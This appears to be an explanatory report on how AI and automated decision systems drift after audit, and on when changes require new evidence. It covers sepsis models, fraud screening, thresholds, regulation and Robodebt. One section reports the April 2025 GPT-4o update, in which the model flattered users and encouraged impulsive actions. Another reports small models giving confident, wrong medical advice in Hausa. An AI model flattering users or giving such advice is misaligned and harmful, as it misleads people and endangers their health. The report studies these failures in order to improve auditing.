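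A lower base rate explains nearly all of this decline. The share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly as the pandemic began. CAN ranks patients and flags the top 10%, so it flags just as many people when fewer will be admitted or die. With sensitivity unchanged, the lower base rate alone would have reduced the predictive value to about 14.4%. This may be why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by removing the inputs that had changed most, such as outpatient visits. Veterans may have been as ill as before but stayed away from hospitals, in which case the outcome had become a worse measure of illness.

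*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which their software, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same. The next table gives two measures for each system. AUROC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are spread out correctly. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Each cell gives the value before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards.

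| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The outpatient system ranked patients almost as well as before, while the other three became noticeably worse at it. Base rates varied by less than one percentage point within each system, so they can't explain much of the change. Calibration worsened as more inputs were missing or late, for instance because laboratory results were still pending when the system made its prediction.

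Treatment may explain part of the decline. If a warning leads doctors to prevent the event, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls this problem confounding medical interventions. Preventing events among the patients with the highest predicted risks would lower the calibration slope, and the slope fell furthest for the intensive care and sepsis systems, the two that prompt ward staff to act.

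A model's ranking of patients often stays accurate for longer than its calibration. If everyone's risk halves, the model still puts patients in the right order, but its predicted risks are twice what they should be. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking stayed stable and calibration worsened. It also describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital remained effective for over a year after training.

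Calibration can be easier to repair than ranking. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on data from a later period. The models' predicted risks were off by seven to eight percentage points on average, and recalibration removed 64% to 93% of that error, which is consistent with a changed base rate. But the recalibration used outcomes from the later period, which a lender wouldn't have until the loans ended.

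How fast a model declines also depends on how its developers trained it. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), models trained on one hospital system's records and tested on another's lost between 2.6% and 11.5% of their performance in two years, depending on the training method. Models trained with another method lost only 1.8% in eight years, but their worst-case performance was the lowest at the start.

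*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The study simulated deployments of models that predict quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, a flight's delay or a share price. The researchers trained each model on a year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and repeated this 20,000 times with different dates. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model remained accurate throughout. The 91% figure doesn't measure how large the declines were, and *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

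### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

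Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the drop, which could be mistaken for drift, to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Repeating Epic's own test every month would not have exposed the problem.

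*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the drop in patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra alerts were wrong.

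Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's flags were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. As of August 2025, 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. These results don't show whether the old version's accuracy has changed since 2019, because the definition of sepsis and most of the hospitals were different.

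### Why fraud is harder to track

Unlike patients, fraudsters change their behavior to fool a classifier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who make their payments resemble legitimate ones, so the pattern of fraud changes while the data look the same. The better a classifier blocks one kind of fraud, the more reason offenders have to switch to another, and the sooner an old audit may stop applying.

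Banks also find out about their mistakes late. A missed fraud usually comes to light when the customer notices it, and the bank may take weeks or months to settle the dispute. Suppose half of all reports arrive within 30 days, and missed frauds double from 10 to 20 per 10,000 payments. After 30 days, the bank will have heard about only ten of the 20, which is the same as the final count for an earlier month, so nothing seems to have changed. The bank can avoid this mistake by comparing months at the same age. After 30 days, it had heard about five frauds from the earlier month, compared with ten from the later one.

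According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay unrelated to the decision or the correct answer only makes an error estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased, and waiting doesn't fix it, when the system's own decisions determine which answers arrive. If a bank blocks a payment, there is no loss for the customer to dispute, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. A lender likewise never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Either organization could count its misses fairly well but know little about its false positives. To measure those, the bank could contact customers about a random sample of blocked payments. It could also let a small random share of flagged payments through, which would allow some fraud.

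### Monitoring the inputs

The easiest way to look for drift is to monitor the system's input data, because nobody has to check any decisions. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff count each algorithm's runs, watch for new scanner models and compare patients' characteristics with those in the development data. They use control charts, which mark a number's normal range and show when a new value falls outside it.

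For two algorithms, the weekly count dropped to zero. In one case, technologists had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the hospital's software had stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. An audit of the algorithm's decisions couldn't have found this fault, because there were no decisions to check.

In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing and late inputs changed before calibration worsened or at the same time. That makes them a useful early warning, particularly for the outpatient system, where confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to arrive.

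Input monitoring can also flag changes that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Large samples make this likely. With a million payments in each of two months, an increase in the share of foreign payments from 10.0% to 10.1% is statistically significant.

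Some drift cannot be detected from unlabeled data at all. In the bank example, the relation between recipients and fraud changed, but the number of payments to new recipients and the number of flags both stayed at 160. Wrong decisions rose from 100 to 180. A monitor that uses only payments and flags would produce the same result before and after the change, because its data would be the same. Better statistics cannot fix this, because only the labels distinguish the two situations.

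Unlabeled data can reveal more if the auditor is willing to assume what kind of drift has occurred. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, mention a method that estimates a new base rate from a classifier's outputs, on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. With two classes it amounts to the correction formula for imperfect reviewers:

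new base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

When fraud halved in the example, the classifier flagged 1.2% of payments, from which the formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.5%. When the mix changed instead, the classifier flagged 3.2%, and the formula gives a base rate of 3.0%, although the true rate was 1.8%. When the relation changed, the formula gives the correct base rate of 1%, but the auditor would still believe that the classifier caught 80% of frauds when it caught only 40%.

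The same caution applies to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), which adapts control charts for cases where the correct answers arrive late. Tan, who works at American Express, found that the method performed well in simulations, but such a chart can detect only changes that affect the data it uses.

### Checking fresh cases

Monitoring calibration takes little extra work where outcomes are recorded anyway, as with deaths or transfers to intensive care. But delays in those outcomes delay the monitoring, and any bias from treatment or blocked payments affects it. The system must also output probabilities.

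The most direct way to detect a change in accuracy is to have people check a new random sample of decisions. Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, but they can't do this when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about the United Kingdom, therefore proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software reported as normal.

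Small increases in a low error rate are hard to detect this way. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change from p₁ to p₂, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an auditor needs this many checked cases in each of two samples, one from before and one from after:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change in the error rate | Checked cases in each sample |
|---|---|
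| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

At five minutes per case, 2,300 checks take about 190 hours. An organization that checks 100 cases a week would need more than five months to complete them, and the error rate might change again in the meantime.

The size of the original audit also matters. If it covered only 300 cases and the true error rate was 1%, the auditor would expect three errors. That baseline is so uncertain that the auditor would detect a doubling of the error rate less than half the time, even with an unlimited second sample. The auditor can avoid relying on the old result by testing the new sample against a fixed standard. About 980 cases are enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from a standard of 1%, because only one sample contributes sampling error.

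Dolin and colleagues recommend two kinds of formal test for medical AI, one for a decline since approval and one for falling below a required standard. Both start by assuming that performance is still acceptable. As with comparisons between groups, a small sample will often miss a real problem unless the hospital reverses that assumption.

### Surveillance plans and what regulators ask

Dolin and colleagues also write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They take the figure from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of reporting gaps in 692 FDA-approved AI devices, which found that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A prospective study is more demanding than a plan, and the 9% measures only what the approval documents contain. The share of devices that someone actually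 monitors could be higher, since a maker could monitor its device without mentioning this in the documents, or lower, if some makers never carried out the studies.

Reports of harm are a weak substitute for monitoring. Lin and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI devices they studied had reported adverse events, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, or, as with recalls, their errors may go unnoticed.

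Regulators ask for monitoring in general terms. Dolin and colleagues cite FDA guidance on medical software, which calls for statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, and NIST's risk management framework, which also stresses monitoring after deployment. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, neither the FDA nor European authorities specify methods for detecting a decline in performance. Chakraborty (2026) notes in *Beyond P-Values* that FDA guidance on adaptive AI also doesn't specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. Makers and hospitals therefore have to choose the measures, sample sizes and alarm levels themselves. If they monitor only the inputs, they can miss concept drift entirely.

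## Changes of settings, model or use after the audit

After an audit, organizations change thresholds, install new versions and use existing systems for new purposes. Unlike drift, which happens while the system stays the same, these changes are deliberate, so organizations can test them beforehand. The risk is that a change seems too small to need new evidence, or that the people relying on the audit never hear about it.

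### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are truly positive. An audit finds that 90% of the classifier's flags are correct. The organization then lowers the threshold to catch more of the positives.

| | People flagged | Right | Wrong | Positive predictive value | Share of all positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,333 | 1,200 | 133 | 90% | 60% |
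| Lower threshold | 2,480 | 1,500 | 980 | 60% | 75% |
| Added people only | 1,147 | 300 | 847 | 26% | 15% |

The added people all scored below the original threshold, so a sample of flagged cases couldn't have included any of them. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to this group, in which only 26% of flags are right. The share is probably even lower among people who barely reach the new threshold.

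Whether to lower the threshold depends only on the people this would add to the list. If a wrong flag does as much harm as a right one does good, the original list has a net value of 1,200 − 133, or 1,067. The change adds 300 right flags and 847 wrong ones, which cuts the net value to 520. A manager who saw only that 60% of all flags on the longer list were right might still think the change had been worthwhile.

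An auditor can discover this with few checks by sampling only the added people. In a random sample of 50 of them, about 13 flags (26%) would be right, far below 90%. If the auditor sampled the whole longer list instead, more than half the checks would be on people the original audit already covers.

Raising the threshold requires less new evidence. If the auditor kept the score of each sampled case, they can drop the cases below the new threshold and recalculate the predictive value from the rest. The same sample shows what share of the correct flags the organization would lose, but not how many positives it misses in total. An organization that uses the sample to choose its threshold needs a new sample to confirm the result.

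The threshold can also shift even if nobody changes a setting. If an agency investigates 1,333 people every month and true positives become rarer, it has to accept lower scores to fill its quota. Officers reportedly did this with Lavender when targets ran out.

### New versions that fail on different cases

If an auditor runs the old and new versions of a system on the same 10,000 cases, the two can have the same average accuracy and still get different cases wrong.

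| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,200 | 300 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

Both versions have an error rate of 5%, but the new one fails on 300 cases that the old one got right. Software developers call such failures regressions. They can do harm even when the overall error rate hasn't changed, because people adapt to a system's known weaknesses. If staff have learned to double-check handwritten forms, and the new version reads handwriting well but misreads faint scans, they will miss its mistakes.

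Running both versions on the same cases also saves work. When only two answers are possible and the versions disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the auditor can measure the change by checking only the 600 disagreements. The standard error of the difference in error rates is then about 0.25 percentage points. It would be 1.8 points if the auditor instead checked a separate random sample of 300 cases for each version. To estimate the new version's total error rate, the auditor also needs to check a sample of the agreements, because both versions give the same wrong answer in 200 cases. The same applies when a medical device is compared with its predicate. The cases should be new, since developers may have tuned the new version to the original audit sample.

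Comparing two versions of a language model requires an extra control because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 9% of its answers will change from right to wrong between two runs, and another 9% from wrong to right. An auditor who ran the old and new versions once each could mistake the right-to-wrong changes for regressions. Running the old version twice shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

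The prompt is also part of the system. Most products add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user types, and editing them can change the answers even if the model stays the same. A supplier may replace the model behind a service. An organization that records the model version, prompt and threshold with every decision can at least tell which decisions an audit covers.

Even an update to a different system can change how an audited system behaves. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery. A second program monitors their vital signs after surgery and raises alerts at a lower threshold for patients rated high-risk. If an update to the first program moves 500 elderly patients out of the high-risk class,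 the second program, which nobody has changed, will raise alerts about them only at stronger signs of trouble.

### Approving updates in advance

Auditing every new version takes time, so a company might prefer an audit that also covers its future updates. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out when this is possible. Their main example is a fairness measure, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive answer. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions but not the model itself. The company declares a set of models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the difference within a chosen tolerance of its current value. The company may then switch to any of these.

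The paper defines two guarantees, each of which holds with a chosen confidence. Under the weak one, the auditor finds a single model in the declared set that matches the current model as closely as the set allows. Under the strong one, the auditor finds all the acceptable models and includes no unacceptable ones. For a finite set, the paper gives this sample size for the weak guarantee, up to a constant factor:

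n = (18 / tolerance²) × ln(8 × number of declared models / δ)

As in the zero-error rule, δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a δ of 0.05 and 1,000 declared models, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions. Declaring a million models would raise this only to about 136,000, but tightening the tolerance to one point would multiply the number of decisions by 25. These numbers are large because they cover the worst case. An auditor who waits until the company has chosen a replacement needs only about 770 decisions per group to measure that model's difference to within five points.

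When the declared set is infinite, the sample size needed depends on how many distinct patterns of treating the two groups its models can produce. If the models can produce any pattern on any number of cases, no sample is large enough, which agrees with Godinot and colleagues' result.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a simple model with more complex ones on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about students. With 1,000 samples, the estimated share of acceptable replacements was within half a percentage point of the true share. The estimated difference between groups was off by 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which gives an error below 0.5 points for accepted models.

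A replacement model can also preserve a fairness measure while changing individual decisions. If the current model approves half of the men and half of the women, a replacement that approves the other half of each group keeps the difference in approval rates at zero but reverses every decision. The framework can handle the overall error rate instead, but that rate can also stay constant while the errors move to other cases.

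### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw the problem by April 27 and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

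The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behavior. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

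The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because people often like being agreed with. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. The testers' unease turned out to be better evidence, but it is hard to say how much weight it deserved at the time because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have shown this. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy.

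Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioral problems, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The account gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much more sycophantic the model became. It mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a test result for "GPT-4o" means little without a date or version.

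### New users and new purposes

A system can also fail because different people start using it. Suppose 2% of a health service's users write in Hausa, and its chatbot gets 50% of their questions wrong, compared with 4% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which is within a limit of 5%. If the service expands to a region where 80% of users write in Hausa, the error rate there will be about 41%.

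In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in English and Hausa on 12 medical questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One question asked whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop treatment, which Nigerian guidelines forbid. Five models were small enough to run offline on ordinary computers, and the sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the 128 responses on a scale from 2 (correct) through 0 (wrong or unintelligible) to −1 (harmful).

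The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. One model usually timed out without answering, and another sometimes answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. Others gave fluent, confident but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient may follow it. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it didn't help them in Hausa.

The paper calls the small models harmful on average in Hausa, which is too strong for a score of −0.03, especially since the second rater's scores averaged 0.18. The raters also disagreed about which responses were harmful. One rater counted a garbled answer to an emergency as harmful because the patient would not learn to seek help, and the other usually did not. The share of the small models' Hausa responses rated harmful fell from 38% to 25% after the researchers settled on a rule.

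Gabriel and colleagues conclude from the frontier model's scores, 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, that the language itself isn't the obstacle. But some of the model's responses are missing because of technical errors. The published averages and the total of 128 are consistent if it contributed only eight responses, four in each language and all about tuberculosis. That is far too few to approve it for medical use in Hausa. The drop among the small models is large enough to take seriously, even though 12 questions can't give a precise error rate. A developer who wants to offer a medical chatbot in Hausa should test that specific model in Hausa.

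A new purpose can make the old audit irrelevant even if the users stay the same. CERRE describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it to choose employees for promotion. A good cashier isn't necessarily a good manager, so the original audit's definition of a correct decision no longer applies, and checking more entry-level applicants wouldn't fix that.

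The purpose can also change gradually. CERRE's other example is a general-purpose assistant a company gives all its employees. HR staff first use it to summarize applicants' CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates systematically. Nobody has decided to automate hiring, but the assistant's mistakes now affect who gets a job.

### From advising to deciding: Robodebt

An output that is an adequate reason to investigate can still be useless as a final decision. As with Lavender, when the human check is removed, nobody catches the wrong flags before they become decisions.

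In Australia, a mismatch between the income a welfare recipient had reported and their tax records once led only to a manual review by a compliance officer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission report reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In early 2015, the government began piloting the program that became known as Robodebt. By Christmas 2016, the program was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. A notice isn't a completed review, but the government was contacting about as many people each week as officers had reviewed in a year.

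Services Australia, the agency responsible, says it calculated some of the debts by averaging people's annual income. Someone who received benefits for half the tax year and then earned A$26,000 in a job would appear to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Michigan's MiDAS reportedly made the same averaging mistake with quarterly wages.

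The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. An audit that compared the averages with people's actual fortnightly pay could have exposed the inaccuracy, but a low error rate would not have made the method lawful.

OpenAI withdrew its faulty update within days. The Australian government kept the robodebt scheme until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. AAP reported in *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

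In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarizes the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer is only part of the remedy, and adds protection by looking at evidence that the software didn't use, such as payslips. An official who applied the same averaging rule would have calculated the same wrong debts. The Royal Commission also recommended that governments give people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed and make the rules behind the software available to independent experts.

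An audit should therefore measure the system's output before anyone corrects it. An organization that has only recorded the final decisions of people working with a system doesn't know how the system would perform alone.

### Rules on when a change needs new evidence

In the United States, a company that makes an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve future updates along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the company's plan describe the changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the testing part should cover how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for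 each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new application.

The advantage of such a plan is that the company commits to its tests before it knows the results. But the tests need a fixed standard, so that small losses of accuracy can't build up as they could in a chain of predicate devices.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to what it calls high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change, including a customer, takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. Under EU product rules, the new assessment doesn't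 have to repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect.

The definition of substantial modification leaves the status of many ordinary changes unclear. CERRE discusses an HR department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's settings page, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Either could count as a substantial modification, depending on what the original assessment anticipated. A provider can therefore avoid later assessments by giving the first one a broad scope, which is reasonable only if the evidence covers that whole scope. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still pending in June 2026.

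The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these new dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, some older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This could give a company a reason not to update an outdated system.

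US bank regulators leave more to the banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says the timing of validation varies with how often and how much a model changes. If a bank extends a model to a new use, the guidance recommends considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. It also recommends validating models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor won't reveal how they work.

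The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably wouldn't cover a bank's version of Robodebt's income averaging. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new text drops the earlier requirement for an annual review.

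The three sets of rules would treat a lowered threshold differently. The maker of a US medical device could make the change without a new application if its approved plan described it. An EU provider would have to check whether its original assessment had provided for the change, and a US bank would mostly decide for itself.

### The evidence each change calls for

An organization can gather new evidence before a regulator requires it. The table applies if the organization has a valid audit of the original system and nothing else has changed.

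| Change | What the old audit still covers | New evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Flagged cases above the new threshold, if the auditor kept their scores | A recalculation from those cases, and a sample of unflagged cases if misses matter |
| Lower threshold | Cases above the old threshold | A random sample of the added cases |
| Retrained or replaced model | The old version's error rate, for comparison | Both versions' decisions on the same recent cases, with checks of all or a sample of the disagreements and a sample of the agreements |
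| New prompt for a language model | The results with the old prompt, for comparison | The same comparison, with repeated runs to measure chance differences |
| Several changes at once | The results for the system before the changes | A test of the final combination, including behaviors that the old tests didn't measure |
| Update to a system that supplies inputs | Results with the old inputs | A test of the receiving system with the new inputs |
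| New language or group of users | The original users | A random sample from the new group, with its own error limit |
| New purpose | Usually nothing | A new definition of an error, a suitable reference standard and a new audit |
| Removal of human review | The system's uncorrected error rate, if the audit measured it | A check of the system's output before human correction, against an error limit that assumes nobody will catch mistakes |

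## Scheduling repeat audits and widening automation in stages

Even an organization that never changes its system has to decide how long to rely on an audit. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for banks that screen payments for fraud. The bank automatically approves payments with low fraud scores and blocks those with high scores, leaving the rest to analysts. In each period, such as a day, the rule determines which scores the bank may handle automatically, based on how many cases people have checked, how many errors they found and how old the cases are.

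### Why old results can't guarantee current accuracy

Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that at most 2% of the payments it automatically approves today are fraudulent. It has today's scores and the audit results from earlier months, but it doesn't yet know which of today's payments are fraudulent.

Deng proves that no such guarantee is possible without an assumption about change. The proof compares two worlds in which the bank has exactly the same data, but every payment the bank approves today is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. Any rule that uses only the bank's data must reach the same decision in both worlds. If the rule allows automation, the error rate is 0% in one world and 100% in the other, so the rule can't guarantee any limit below 100%.

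The argument holds even though the second world is extremely unlikely. Any guarantee must assume that this world is not the real one, and neither a larger sample of old cases nor a closer look at current scores can replace that assumption. The same problem occurs in a milder form when monitoring misses concept drift, as in the earlier example of fraudsters who switch to familiar recipients.

### A rule that charges for age

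Deng's assumption is a cap on how fast the error rate can rise. The organization sets the cap before it looks at the audit's errors, and may automate an action if:

upper bound from audited cases + allowed drift per period × mean evidence age ≤ error limit

If the audit finds no errors, the zero-error rule gives the number of cases it needs, with the drift allowance (allowed drift times age) subtracted from the limit:

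n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (limit − drift allowance))

The table applies this to a single test at 95% confidence with an error limit of 2%, assuming the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a month.

| Mean evidence age | Share of the limit used by drift | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 149 |
| 10 months | 50% | 299 |
| 15 months | 75% | 598 |
| 19 months | 95% | 2,995 |
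| 20 months | 100% | No number is enough |

The rule also determines the age at which an audit's evidence can no longer justify automation. This age is the gap between the limit and the upper bound, divided by the allowed drift. An audit of 299 error-free cases has an upper bound of 1%, so under these assumptions it can justify automation until its evidence is ten months old.

An organization that tests many thresholds, or retests the same one, needs more cases because each test is another chance to approve a bad system. Deng tests up to 40 thresholds for each of the two automatic actions in every period and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all these tests. With no drift allowance, a 2% limit then requires 390 error-free cases in the first period and 846 in the hundredth, compared with 149 for a single test.

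### How often to repeat the audit

Frequent audits can be smaller because their evidence is fresher, but there are more of them. Suppose the limit and the allowed drift are the same as before, and it takes two months to learn whether a decision was right. Each audit has to remain valid until the results of the next one arrive, so its evidence gets as old as the interval between audits plus two months.

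| Months between audits | Age of evidence at replacement | Error-free cases per audit | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 175 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 5 months | 199 | 796 |
| 6 | 8 months | 249 | 498 |
| 9 | 11 months | 332 | 443 |
| 12 | 14 months | 498 | 498 |
| 15 | 17 months | 998 | 798 |
| 18 | 20 months | No number is enough | – |

The interval that requires the least auditing over time is nine months, half of the 18 months at which the schedule becomes impossible. But if the error rate rose faster than assumed, the organization might not find out for most of a year.

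A rolling sample needs fewer checks and gives earlier warning. If the organization checks 20 random cases every month and pools the latest 12 months of results, it has 240 cases with a mean age of 7.5 months. With no errors, the upper bound is 1.24% and the drift allowance is 0.75%, for a total of 1.99%, just within the 2% limit. This takes 240 checks a year instead of 443 because the average age of the evidence stays constant instead of rising until the next audit.

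The total depends on the length of the window. Six months of such checks would give only 120 cases, and the total would be 2.9%. Three years would give 720 cases, but their age would raise the total to 2.4%. Deng requires the organization to choose the window before seeing the errors, since it could otherwise pick the window with the fewest. The monthly retests also need a correction for repeated testing, or an anytime-valid bound.

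### Selective labels

Ordinary operations don't supply the cases this rule needs. While analysts decide every payment, the bank learns something about each one. Once the software approves or blocks payments automatically, many outcomes stay unknown, as with the blocked payments described earlier. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes become known.

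Suppose a bank approves 100,000 payments automatically and sends 5,000 suspicious ones to analysts. Of the approved payments, 300 are fraudulent, and customers report 180 of those. From complaints alone, the bank would estimate an error rate of 0.18%, when the real rate is 0.3%. It can't correct the estimate without knowing what share of frauds customers report. The analysts' cases don't help either, because if they find 1,000 frauds among their 5,000 payments, that 20% rate applies only to payments the software flagged as suspicious.

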